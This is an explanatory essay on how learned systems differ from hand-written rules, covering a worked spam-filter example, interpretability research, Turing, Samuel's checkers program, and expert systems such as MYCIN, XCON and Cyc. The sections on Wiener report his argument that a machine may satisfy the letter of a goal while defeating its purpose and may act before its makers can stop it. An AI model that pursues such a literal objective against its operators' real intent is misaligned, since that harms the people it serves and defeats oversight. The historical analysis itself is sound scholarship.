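# Machine learning versus formalised knowledge: systems that learn tasks in ways their makers do not know

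## Writing rules and learning from data

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns to do a task from examples or trial and error, rather than from instructions a person wrote for that task. In the older approach, formalised knowledge, people write out what the task requires as explicit rules, facts or equations, and the machine applies them. A rule joins a condition to a consequence ("if the pressure passes this limit, open the valve"), and anyone who can read it knows what the machine will do when the condition holds. Tax software still runs largely on written rules, but the programs that translate text, recognise faces or hold a conversation are nearly all learned systems, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted to fit data or increase reward.

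Someone who writes rules for a task has to know how to do it, but someone can train a system to do the task without knowing how, and may still not know afterwards. Alan Turing described this situation in 1950.

Textbooks often contrast classical programming with machine learning by their inputs and outputs. In François Chollet and J. J. Allaire's 2018 version, which the online course text *Machine learning as programming paradigm* follows, a classical programmer supplies rules and data and gets answers, while machine learning starts from data and answers and produces rules. The word "rules" is used loosely here, because machine learning produces a set of numbers inside a formula, and whether anyone could restate those numbers as rules depends on the system.

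### A spam filter made both ways

Suppose an email filter checks for only two words, "free" and "meeting". We can represent a message that contains "free" but not "meeting" as (1,0), a message with both as (1,1), and so on. The written version of the filter is a single line that marks a message as spam if it contains "free" but not "meeting". Whoever wrote it presumably reasoned that advertisers give things away and colleagues arrange meetings.

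The learned version needs training data, that is, cases from which the system learns, here with the right answers attached. Three messages will do: (1,0) is spam, (1,1) is not spam, and (0,1) is not spam. The perceptron, a learning method from the 1950s, gives each message a score:

score = w₁ × free + w₂ × meeting + b

If the score is above 0, the filter calls the message spam. The two weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b are the filter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Many writers call all parameters "weights".) All three start at zero. The procedure takes the messages in turn and changes nothing when the filter is right. When the filter misses a spam message, the procedure adds 1 to the bias and 1 to the weight of each word in the message. When the filter wrongly calls a message spam, the procedure subtracts 1 from the bias and 1 from the weight of each word in that message.

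| Step | Message | Right answer | Score | Verdict | Weights after | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | spam | 0 | not spam, wrong | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (1,1) | not spam | 2 | spam, wrong | (0, −1) | 0 |
| 3 | (0,1) | not spam | −1 | not spam, right | (0, −1) | 0 |
| 4 | (1,0) | spam | 0 | not spam, wrong | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 5 | (1,1) | not spam | 1 | spam, wrong | (0, −2) | 0 |
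| 6 | (0,1) | not spam | −2 | not spam, right | (0, −2) | 0 |
| 7 | (1,0) | spam | 0 | not spam, wrong | (1, −2) | 1 |
| 8 | (1,1) | not spam | 0 | not spam, right | (1, −2) | 1 |
| 9 | (0,1) | not spam | −1 | not spam, right | (1, −2) | 1 |
| 10 | (1,0) | spam | 2 | spam, right | (1, −2) | 1 |

After five corrections the filter gets all three messages right, and its weights stay at (1, −2) and its bias at 1.

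The learned filter classifies every training message the same way as the written rule, but the two disagree on a message with neither word, (0,0). The written rule lets it through because "free" is absent, while the learned filter gives it a score of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and marks it as spam. Nobody chose this result. The bias happened to be 1 when the mistakes stopped, and the procedure never tested the bias alone because every training message contained at least one of the words. Most ordinary mail contains neither word, so the learned filter would throw away most of an inbox.

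The order of the messages also matters. If the same procedure is run on the same three messages in reverse order, it stops after two corrections, at weights (1, −1) and bias 0. A message with neither word now scores 0 and gets through, and the filter gives the same result as the written rule on all four possible messages. Two filters can therefore fit the same data perfectly but treat the most common kind of email differently because of the order of the messages, which the person running the procedure would probably not think of as a decision.

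Generalisation is performance on cases that were not in the training data, and it is usually what people who train a system want. Mathematicians have proved guarantees of generalisation under stated conditions, typically that new cases come from the same source as the training data. In this example, an inbox full of messages with neither word would break that condition.

### Gradient descent

The perceptron's correction is a simple case of the method behind nearly all modern learned systems. Training needs an objective, the score that it tries to improve. Usually the score measures error, so that lower is better, and researchers then call it a loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss by many small changes to the parameters. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the standard formula:

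θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of all parameters, t counts the steps, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The minus sign moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its gradient, and η, the step size or learning rate, controls how far it moves.

In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy works through a loss small enough to follow by hand, L = a × b + a. With a = 2 and b = 3, the loss is 8. If a rises slightly, L rises four times as fast, because a appears in both terms and the two effects add up to b + 1. If b rises slightly, L rises twice as fast, so the gradient is (4, 2). With a step size of 0.01, a falls to 1.96 and b to 2.98, and the loss drops to about 7.80. Training then recalculates the slopes at the new position and takes another step. In a large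 system, the program finds all the slopes in one backward sweep through the calculation, a technique called backpropagation.

The spam filter fits the same pattern. Let the loss on a message be the distance by which its score lies on the wrong side of zero. At step 2 in the table, a harmless message had a score of 2, so the loss was 2, and each of the three parameters was pushing it up at a rate of 1. With a step size of 1, the formula subtracts 1 from each, which is exactly the correction in the table. (A spam message with a score of exactly 0 is a borderline case, which the perceptron counts as a mistake by convention.)

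The formula does not refer to spam or any other subject. Its user has to supply the objective, the data, and another formula with enough adjustable numbers, and none of these describes how to do the task.

### Neural networks and large language models

For most tasks that formula is a neural network, a learned system made of many simple units, called neurons, connected by adjustable weights. Much like the spam filter, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a bias, and passes on a result. One common kind of neuron passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the data, and each later layer takes in the outputs of earlier neurons, so most of the weights in a deep network multiply quantities that no person defined.

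A large language model is a neural network that its makers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and do tasks. Karpathy's program does the first kind of training on a small scale, in 200 lines of code. It trains on about 32,000 first names. At each position in a name, the network gives a probability to each of 27 symbols, the letters a to z and a marker for the start or end of a name. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that comes next. Giving every symbol the same probability, just under 4 per cent, results in a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 steps of training the loss is around 2.37, which means that the right symbol typically gets a probability of about 9 per cent. This modest gain is enough for the program to produce names such as "kamon" and "vialan". No line of the code states which letters go well together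 in a name, and whatever the program has learned about that is stored in its 4,192 parameters.

Commercial models are much bigger. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model with one trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The French company Mistral announced a model of the same size in October 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. These models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, 49 billion in Mistral's case, and the text determines which ones. Learning to predict text is only the first stage of training. Moonshot says on its Kimi site that it made K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more reinforcement learning (training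 by trial and error, with a reward for success) across hundreds of kinds of task.

At one number a second, a person would need nearly 89,000 years to read the parameters of K3.1 Pro. They would learn next to nothing from reading them one at a time, because what a weight contributes depends on the weights around it. The −2 in the spam filter is easy to interpret because it multiplies the presence of a known word and goes straight into the verdict. A weight deep inside a network does neither, and its value alone carries very little information. For example, if a neuron passes on only positive sums, doubling its bias and all its incoming weights while halving all its outgoing weights changes every one of those numbers but leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same.

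### Three things a maker may know

People who say that someone "understands" an AI system often conflate three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of the training procedure: the data, the objective, the layout of the network and the formula for changing the parameters. The second is knowledge of the final parameter values. The third is knowledge of the method those values carry out, meaning the steps by which the system gets from an input to an answer. Someone who writes a rule knows the method from the start, because the rule is the method. Someone who trains a system has the procedure and the values, but the method still has to be worked out, if anyone can do it.

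With the spam filter this takes a minute. The three numbers amount to the rule "spam, unless the message contains 'meeting'", which is simpler than the written rule because the word "free" never changes the verdict. Tests show only what a system does on the cases tried, and both rules give the same verdicts on the three training messages, so testing on those messages would not have revealed the difference.

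In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a large network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well. After training, researchers have every weight and can inspect any step of the calculation, yet they could not say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Simon and colleagues are far more hopeful about theory, but they agree that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden" and attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. That seems right about the training process, but it does little to help someone who wants to know how one particular network reaches its answers. The theory they expect deals mainly in broad statistics of training, so it would add mostly to knowledge of the procedure.

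Lillicrap and Kording also suggest why the method may be hard to state at all. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at noughts and crosses, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for judging a position in the board game Go. If a task depends on an enormous number of details about the world, a system that does it well has to store those details somewhere, and any summary short enough for a person to grasp will leave out much of what makes the system work. This is a conjecture about hard tasks, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks.

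In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (late 2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues studied networks whose weights OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written directly, without training the networks. One of them plays the video game Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two AI models, working separately and without running the network, translated those weights back into ordinary code. The code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations that the researchers tested. So a long list of weights can be readable when it follows a short plan.

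The results were different for trained networks. The researchers trained one on the fairground game Whac-A-Mole, in which the player has to walk to a mole and then hit it, and showed Astra only the weights. In all three attempts, Astra named the game and found the nine holes, whose positions show up in the first layer of weights, but it wrongly inferred that the player catches a mole by stepping on it. When Astra wrote the weights for a handwritten-digit recogniser, with no images to learn from, the network got about 50 per cent of digits right, against nearly 97 per cent for a trained network of the same layout. This hints at why people train networks, since recognising digits, unlike Breakout, apparently cannot be captured in a short program.

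All of this comes from a three-day project on small networks, with only a few runs of most tests, but *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On deliberately constructed networks, the AI reader's success rate stayed at 100 per cent from the easiest tasks to the hardest. On networks with learned weights, it fell as the tasks got harder, although in one set of problems the reader still solved 47 of 49 with at most 64 unlabelled examples.

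## What Turing, Samuel and Wiener said about learning machines

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed teaching computers partly because writing out everything they would need looked too slow. *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, described networks of simple, randomly connected units that a trainer could organise to do a task, and another machine that learned from signals for pleasure and pain. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gave a fuller argument and introduced the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanging typed messages tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing thought a machine could play the game well with about a billion binary digits of storage, roughly half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

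Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, a billion digits would take a million working days, or about fifty years for sixty programmers who worked nearly every day and threw nothing away. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

### The child machine

Turing's alternative was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. If a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", the program might be short. Educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. Turing did not expect the first child program to be right, so experimenters would test how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who can trace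 the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help. The plan therefore assumes that people understand something about the machine, at least while they are designing it.

Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments, which he defined without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

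Turing also saw that rewards carry very little information. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who could discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" only by guessing, and who would take many blows if each wrong guess earned one. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and then to teach it through those orders as well. The limited information in rewards is probably one reason why developers train today's language models first on text, where every word supplies a right answer, and use rewards later.

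Turing left open how much the child program should contain at the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in. In the second case, definitions and propositions would fill most of the store, and each proposition would have a status such as established fact, conjecture or statement by an authority. In his example, the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine records that the teacher said this, combines it with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and derives the order to do its homework. It is built to act on any order that it classes as well established, so it starts the homework.

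This second option is formalised knowledge, but the machine still has much to learn. At each step the rules of logic permit a very large number of inferences, and the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. Turing suggested that an authority could supply some of the guidance for choosing, and the machine could produce the rest from experience. He evidently thought written rules and learning could work together.

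### What the teacher does not know

Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict its behaviour "to some extent". He expected this to apply most strongly to the later education of a machine developed from a well-tried child program. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, which Turing said is a struggle to achieve.

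Turing's words "often" and "very largely" leave room for teachers who understand a good deal, and the paper does not rule out working out the machine's method afterwards. He was also making a forecast, since he had no learned system of any size to examine, and he admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views on thinking machines. Elsewhere in the paper, while deciding what should count as a machine, he wanted to allow for engineers who build one that works but cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because their method was largely experimental. He then restricted the discussion to digital computers for other reasons. He therefore considered such a machine possible, but he did not say in that passage how common they would be.

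Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because a computer follows fixed rules and learning seems to change them. He answered that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which hold only for a time, and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. The spam filter in the previous section likewise uses a fixed procedure to adjust its three numbers when it makes a mistake.

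Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher" or meet some other criterion. He thought there were probably a great many satisfactory behaviours, and that it would be wise to include a random element in the search. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, either by counting up from 51 or by picking numbers at random. The only answer is 81, so counting finds it on the 31st try, whereas random picking takes 149 tries on average. His argument for randomness relies instead on there being many solutions, and on the risk that a systematic search begins in an enormous region that contains none.

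If many behaviours would satisfy the teacher, a satisfied teacher does not know which one the machine has learned. Turing did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his account, and it explains why a teacher could be ignorant of what even a very simple machine has learned. For example, the two spam filters fitted the same three messages but disagreed about most ordinary email.

### The Lovelace objection

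In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote a memoir about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the machine had no pretensions to originate anything, and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have since used the remark as a general objection to machine intelligence, reading it as though it said that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order.

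Turing's 1950 paper contains two replies. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that learns, whether or not Lovelace and Babbage had reason to think of that. Turing's other reply concerned surprise. Machines surprised him very often, he wrote, largely because he worked out what to expect from them in a hurried, slipshod way. Philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact knows at once everything that follows from it, and Turing called this a fallacy. A person can write every instruction in a program and still have to run it to find out what it does. (The paper also mentions a short program of his whose replies he defied anyone to predict.)

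In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme, Turing (1951) agreed that Lovelace had correctly described how people used computers and would mostly go on using them. A mathematician plans the whole calculation in advance and prefers to have as little doubt as possible about what will happen. Turing also accepted that a machine can do only what we order it to do, because anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he argued that we can give the order without knowing what its consequences will be. He compared this to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. He thought we should be pleased, as a teacher is when a pupil does something that nobody explicitly taught.

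The comparison shows that someone can bring about a result without understanding the process. It is less useful for deciding how far to trust the result. Gardeners can rely on a seed because people have planted huge numbers of similar ones and seen what came up. Someone who trains a new kind of system has no such history, and Turing's "to some extent" seems about right for how well they can predict what it will do.

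In his talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said only that he believed the process of programming a machine to think should be closely related to teaching. He also raised the possibility that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and said we would feel greatly humbled even if we kept them in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". His worry was about being outclassed. In 1960 Norbert Wiener put forward the idea that a machine might meet the letter of a goal and defeat its purpose, which appears in neither Turing's 1950 paper nor the talk.

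### Samuel's checkers program

Turing had very few working examples to cite. Arthur Samuel of IBM supplied a much better one with a program that learned checkers (draughts), first shown on television in 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program, after only 8 or 10 hours of playing time. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features of the board that probably mattered. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether having it was good or bad.

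Checkers has roughly 500 billion billion possible positions, far too many for an IBM 704 computer that could do 12,000 additions a second. So the program looked only a few moves ahead, at least three according to the Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2002), counting each player's turn as one move. It then gave a score to each position it had reached:

score = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + w₃ × f₃ + …

Each f is one of 38 features that Samuel chose and wrote code to measure, such as how many more pieces or available moves one side has than the other. Each w is a weight. Using a procedure called minimax, the program worked backwards from these scores, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. This gave it a score for every move it could make now, and it played the best one.

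Samuel tried two ways of improving on this. In rote learning, the program stored the positions it encountered with their scores from its look-ahead. If it searched three moves ahead and reached a stored position that had itself been searched three moves deep, it was in effect searching six moves ahead. At first it scored quick and slow wins equally, so it could hold a winning position without making progress. Samuel gave it a "sense of direction" by reducing a score slightly for each move between that position and the current one, so that quicker wins scored higher. With 53,000 stored positions, the program became a better-than-average novice that played openings and endings well but the middle game poorly.

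The other method, which Samuel called generalisation learning, changed the weights. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a piece is worth 10 points and each extra available move 2 points. With equal pieces and three extra moves, the program scores its position at 6. It then looks ahead and finds that good play by both sides leaves it a piece up with no extra moves, for a score of 10. Looking ahead should give the better estimate, so 6 was too low, which is slight evidence that available moves deserve more weight. The program kept a running record of how often each feature favoured it when the score was too low or counted against it when the score was too high, and adjusted the weights accordingly.

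To produce enough games, Samuel had the program play against itself. One version adjusted its weights after every move while the other kept the same weights throughout the game. If the adjusting version won, the program copied its weights to the other. If it did badly, the program made a large arbitrary change to its scoring formula, in case it had settled on a mediocre one. Good amateurs described the resulting program as "tricky but beatable". It played the middle of the game well but was weak at openings and endings.

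The program adjusted the weights to make the immediate score agree with the score from looking ahead. Better agreement did not necessarily mean more wins, since a formula that gave every position the same score would agree perfectly but be useless for choosing moves. Samuel guarded against this by giving the lead in pieces a large weight that the program could not change.

The press made more of the program than its record justified. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built the much stronger checkers program Chinook, analysed the game in a 1997 book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey had won no major title by then, and the game was a draw until he made an elementary blunder on his 16th move. Later the program made a blunder that should have let him draw. Samuel's published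 notes call that move a master stroke and declare the win certain, and Nealey, who also missed the mistake, praised the machine for a perfect ending. Apparently nobody pointed out the mistake in print for 35 years. Nealey won a six-game rematch by post with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. Samuel's 1967 sequel on a new learning technique, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, still described the program as unable to outplay masters.

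### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He thought people dismissed the dangers because they took this belief to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers.

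IBM's checkers programs were Wiener's main evidence against it. A program with fixed weights plays rigidly, but one that revises its weights based on past games may stop losing to a trick that used to beat it. Wiener described the program as pausing to work out which weights best fitted the games it had won, though Samuel's program did not work quite this way. Such programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and people who had played them found their tactics original. Wiener concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He wrote that this kind of programming deprives the designer and operator of an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

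Wiener accepted that people can probably understand the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later. The danger was that they might do so only after the machine had finished acting, just as a driver with slow enough reactions hits the wall before braking. Being able to stop the machine would then be of little use, because they would not know in time that it needed stopping.

Wiener also argued that a machine may achieve the goal it was given while harming the people who set it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may turn out so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A learning machine trained on a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants may win on points while sacrificing national survival. Wiener compared such machines to the literal-minded magic in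 folk tales and in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. If we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire".

This argument holds even when people understand the method, since the owner could understand every line of the factory's program and still go bankrupt. But learning makes the problem worse, because someone who trains a system decides on the score and leaves the search to find the behaviour. Writing rules requires deciding what the machine should do under each condition, and the writer may notice in the process that a rule has absurd results.

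### Samuel's refutation

*Science* published Wiener's article in May 1960 and Samuel's reply that September, under the same title with "a refutation" added. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that believing otherwise meant believing in magic or believing that human will is an illusion.

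Samuel was right that his program did nothing outside its instructions, and Turing had said much the same about machines in general in 1951. Samuel had written the features, the look-ahead and the procedure for changing the weights. What the program did followed from its instructions and the games it played, so in one sense Samuel and its opponents had put everything in. But he did not know the weights beforehand, and in his 1959 paper he described their correct signs and relative sizes as "unknown and unspecified". His reply comes close to the fallacy, which Turing had described ten years earlier, of assuming that whoever knows the premises also knows what follows from them. The "subsidiary" intentions are a particular difficulty for him, because if a machine can derive new aims by following rules, its programmer may not know what those aims are. Wiener did not need to attribute a will to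 the machine to find this worrying.

Wiener overstated what checkers showed. Someone who loses a game to a program has not lost control of it. Samuel could stop the machine, read the weights and change them, and he knew what each weight multiplied because he had chosen the features himself. In this respect the program was much closer to the spam filter than to a modern neural network. Speed was not a problem either, since in the postal rematch the program averaged about a minute a move and Nealey about three. The program is good evidence that a maker may be unable to foresee what a learned system will do. The misjudged "master stroke" suggests that a maker may also fail to recognise a mistake afterwards, but neither problem means that the machine has escaped the maker's control.

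A draft that Samuel wrote two decades later, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), gives some support to a weaker version of Wiener's claim. Samuel recalled that the limits of the original learning method "only slowly became apparent". With the later version, players below master level discovered weaknesses and led the machine into positions where it did very badly. So Samuel learned about important faults from opponents, even though he could read every number.

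Samuel's reply does not refute the bottle factory example. If a machine's intentions are exactly the ones that its programmer specified, it will carry out a badly specified intention too. Samuel did not come to accept this. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and complained that people who shared the view were blaming the computer for human failings. Yet Wiener also thought the danger lay in people. In an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called it "essentially intellectual laziness". In his comments, Samuel quoted with approval an earlier paper in which Wiener described the dangers of machines as merely those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. The two men agreed more than their language suggests about who was at fault,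 but they disagreed about whether this was a reason to worry.

By then Samuel had a different complaint about the program. It had improved by changing its weights until it played more like the experts in published games, and he now considered this "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of any merit in the procedure. People learn far more effectively when an expert explains the reasoning behind a move, but nobody had ever given the program such explanations. Samuel had come to regard this as a grievous omission and hoped to correct it.

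## Attempts to write expert knowledge down as rules

Samuel came to regret that nobody had explained good moves to his checkers program. From the mid-1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and others at Stanford University built programs almost entirely from what specialists could explain. These expert systems apply if-then rules that their builders collect from specialists. Each has a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, a general-purpose program that works out which rules apply to a given case. Their builders hoped that a doctor or engineer who could not program could still read and correct the knowledge base.

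Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, placed such programs on a "middle road". Experts articulate most of the knowledge these programs use, usually as ready-made tactics for solving problems rather than as first principles. "High-road" programs reasoned from first principles, but in steps so small that they were usually too slow for large practical problems.

### MYCIN

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. In slightly simplified English, one of its several hundred rules was: if the organism stains gram-positive, is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. (Gram staining is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups.)

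The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a specialist's judgement of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Suppose the doctor is sure about the stain and the shape but enters only 0.8 for the chains. MYCIN multiplies the lowest of the three values by the rule's factor, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If another rule independently supports the same conclusion at 0.4, the program combines the two values x and y as x + y(1 − x), so the total rises to 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74.

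MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it started from a question and searched for rules that could answer it. The choice of drug depended on which organisms were probably present, so the program gathered the rules whose conclusions named an organism. Each condition in those rules then became a new question. The program tried any other rules that could settle it and, if there were none, prompted the doctor for the answer.

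Suppose MYCIN asks whether the organism grows in chains. A doctor who doesn't see why this matters can type WHY, and the program prints the streptococcus rule and notes that its first two conditions already hold. Typing WHY again brings up the rule one level higher, which uses the organism's identity to choose a drug. HOW works in the opposite direction. After MYCIN has concluded that the organism is probably a streptococcus, the doctor can type HOW to see the rules behind that conclusion, then ask how the program established each condition. The program can give these explanations simply by keeping a record of which rules it has tried.

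MYCIN's explanations could include only what was written in its rules. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN and later tried to teach medical students from its knowledge base, gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently discolour developing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so WHY could not produce it.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program against people. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.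 Eight outside experts then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
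| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The best specialist got 50 acceptable ratings, two fewer than MYCIN, so the result supports the claim that MYCIN was as good as the specialists, but not much more. The low scores all round show how much the experts disagreed. In one case MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, but the other four evaluators wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. With ten cases, one or two such disagreements could have changed the ranking. Still, the blinding removed a source of bias that had made an earlier evaluation hard to interpret, and three of the five specialists were qualified to be evaluators themselves.

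Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's performance partly to its thoroughness. A rare disease stays in the program once somebody has entered it, and MYCIN took account of a week of headaches that pointed to tuberculosis. But somebody else had to suspect an infection first. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from 1978, opens with the line "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. Its evaluators had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible, and a high score on written cases could not settle those questions.

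### XCON

XCON, by contrast, went into daily use while it was still making many mistakes. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the components of their computers, and the orders often lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. DEC had tried several times to automate the checking with conventional programs and failed. In 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose program, first called R1, completed the orders and laid out the components in their cabinets.

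McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, described a prototype program for configuring computer orders. It had about 250 rules, which took three person-months to write, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, and two thirds of its knowledge dealt with special situations rather than the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, most of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. DEC began using the program in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon. From May to December, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of the orders. McDermott concluded that the program had still been "a very inexperienced configurer", although only around two fifths of the reports concerned wrong or missing rules. The rest came from bad component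 data, bad input and confused staff.

XCON had about 850 rules by the end of 1980, and *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) gave a figure of 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported 6,200 rules by 1987, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly twelve changed rules every working day. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* says XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. Neither account explains how the savings were calculated, and the figure is hard to assess without knowing what DEC would otherwise have done.

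Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The company's engineers needed about a year and considerable help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, so specialists could not simply edit the rules, as had been hoped. By 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make maintenance easier.

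### Cyc

MYCIN and XCON did not need common-sense facts, such as that people have heads or that rain makes things wet. Douglas Lenat thought that narrow programs were brittle because they lacked this kind of knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write it all down.

Lenat and Marcus (2023) explained in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* how Cyc's staff decided what to include. The staff looked at ordinary sentences and asked what the writer had assumed the reader would know. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns do not. A staff member would generalise this to "animals have heads", and add that an animal normally has only one, keeps it for life and does not share it with another animal. A good generalisation could replace many specific rules. A single rule about the classification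 of living things spared the staff from writing something like a hundred million rules such as "a moose is not a mouse".

By 2023 Cyc had tens of millions of assertions, which Lenat and Marcus described as hand-written. The work had taken about fifty people four decades, or 2,000 person-years. That is at least five assertions per hour worked, so Cyc's software tools must have produced a good part of them. Turing's 1950 estimate for programming the imitation game by hand works out at 3,000 person-years. Cyc had taken about two-thirds of that, but it could not hold an open-ended conversation. Lenat and Marcus, who argued in Cyc's favour, conceded that it was often too slow, that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that ChatGPT handled language better.

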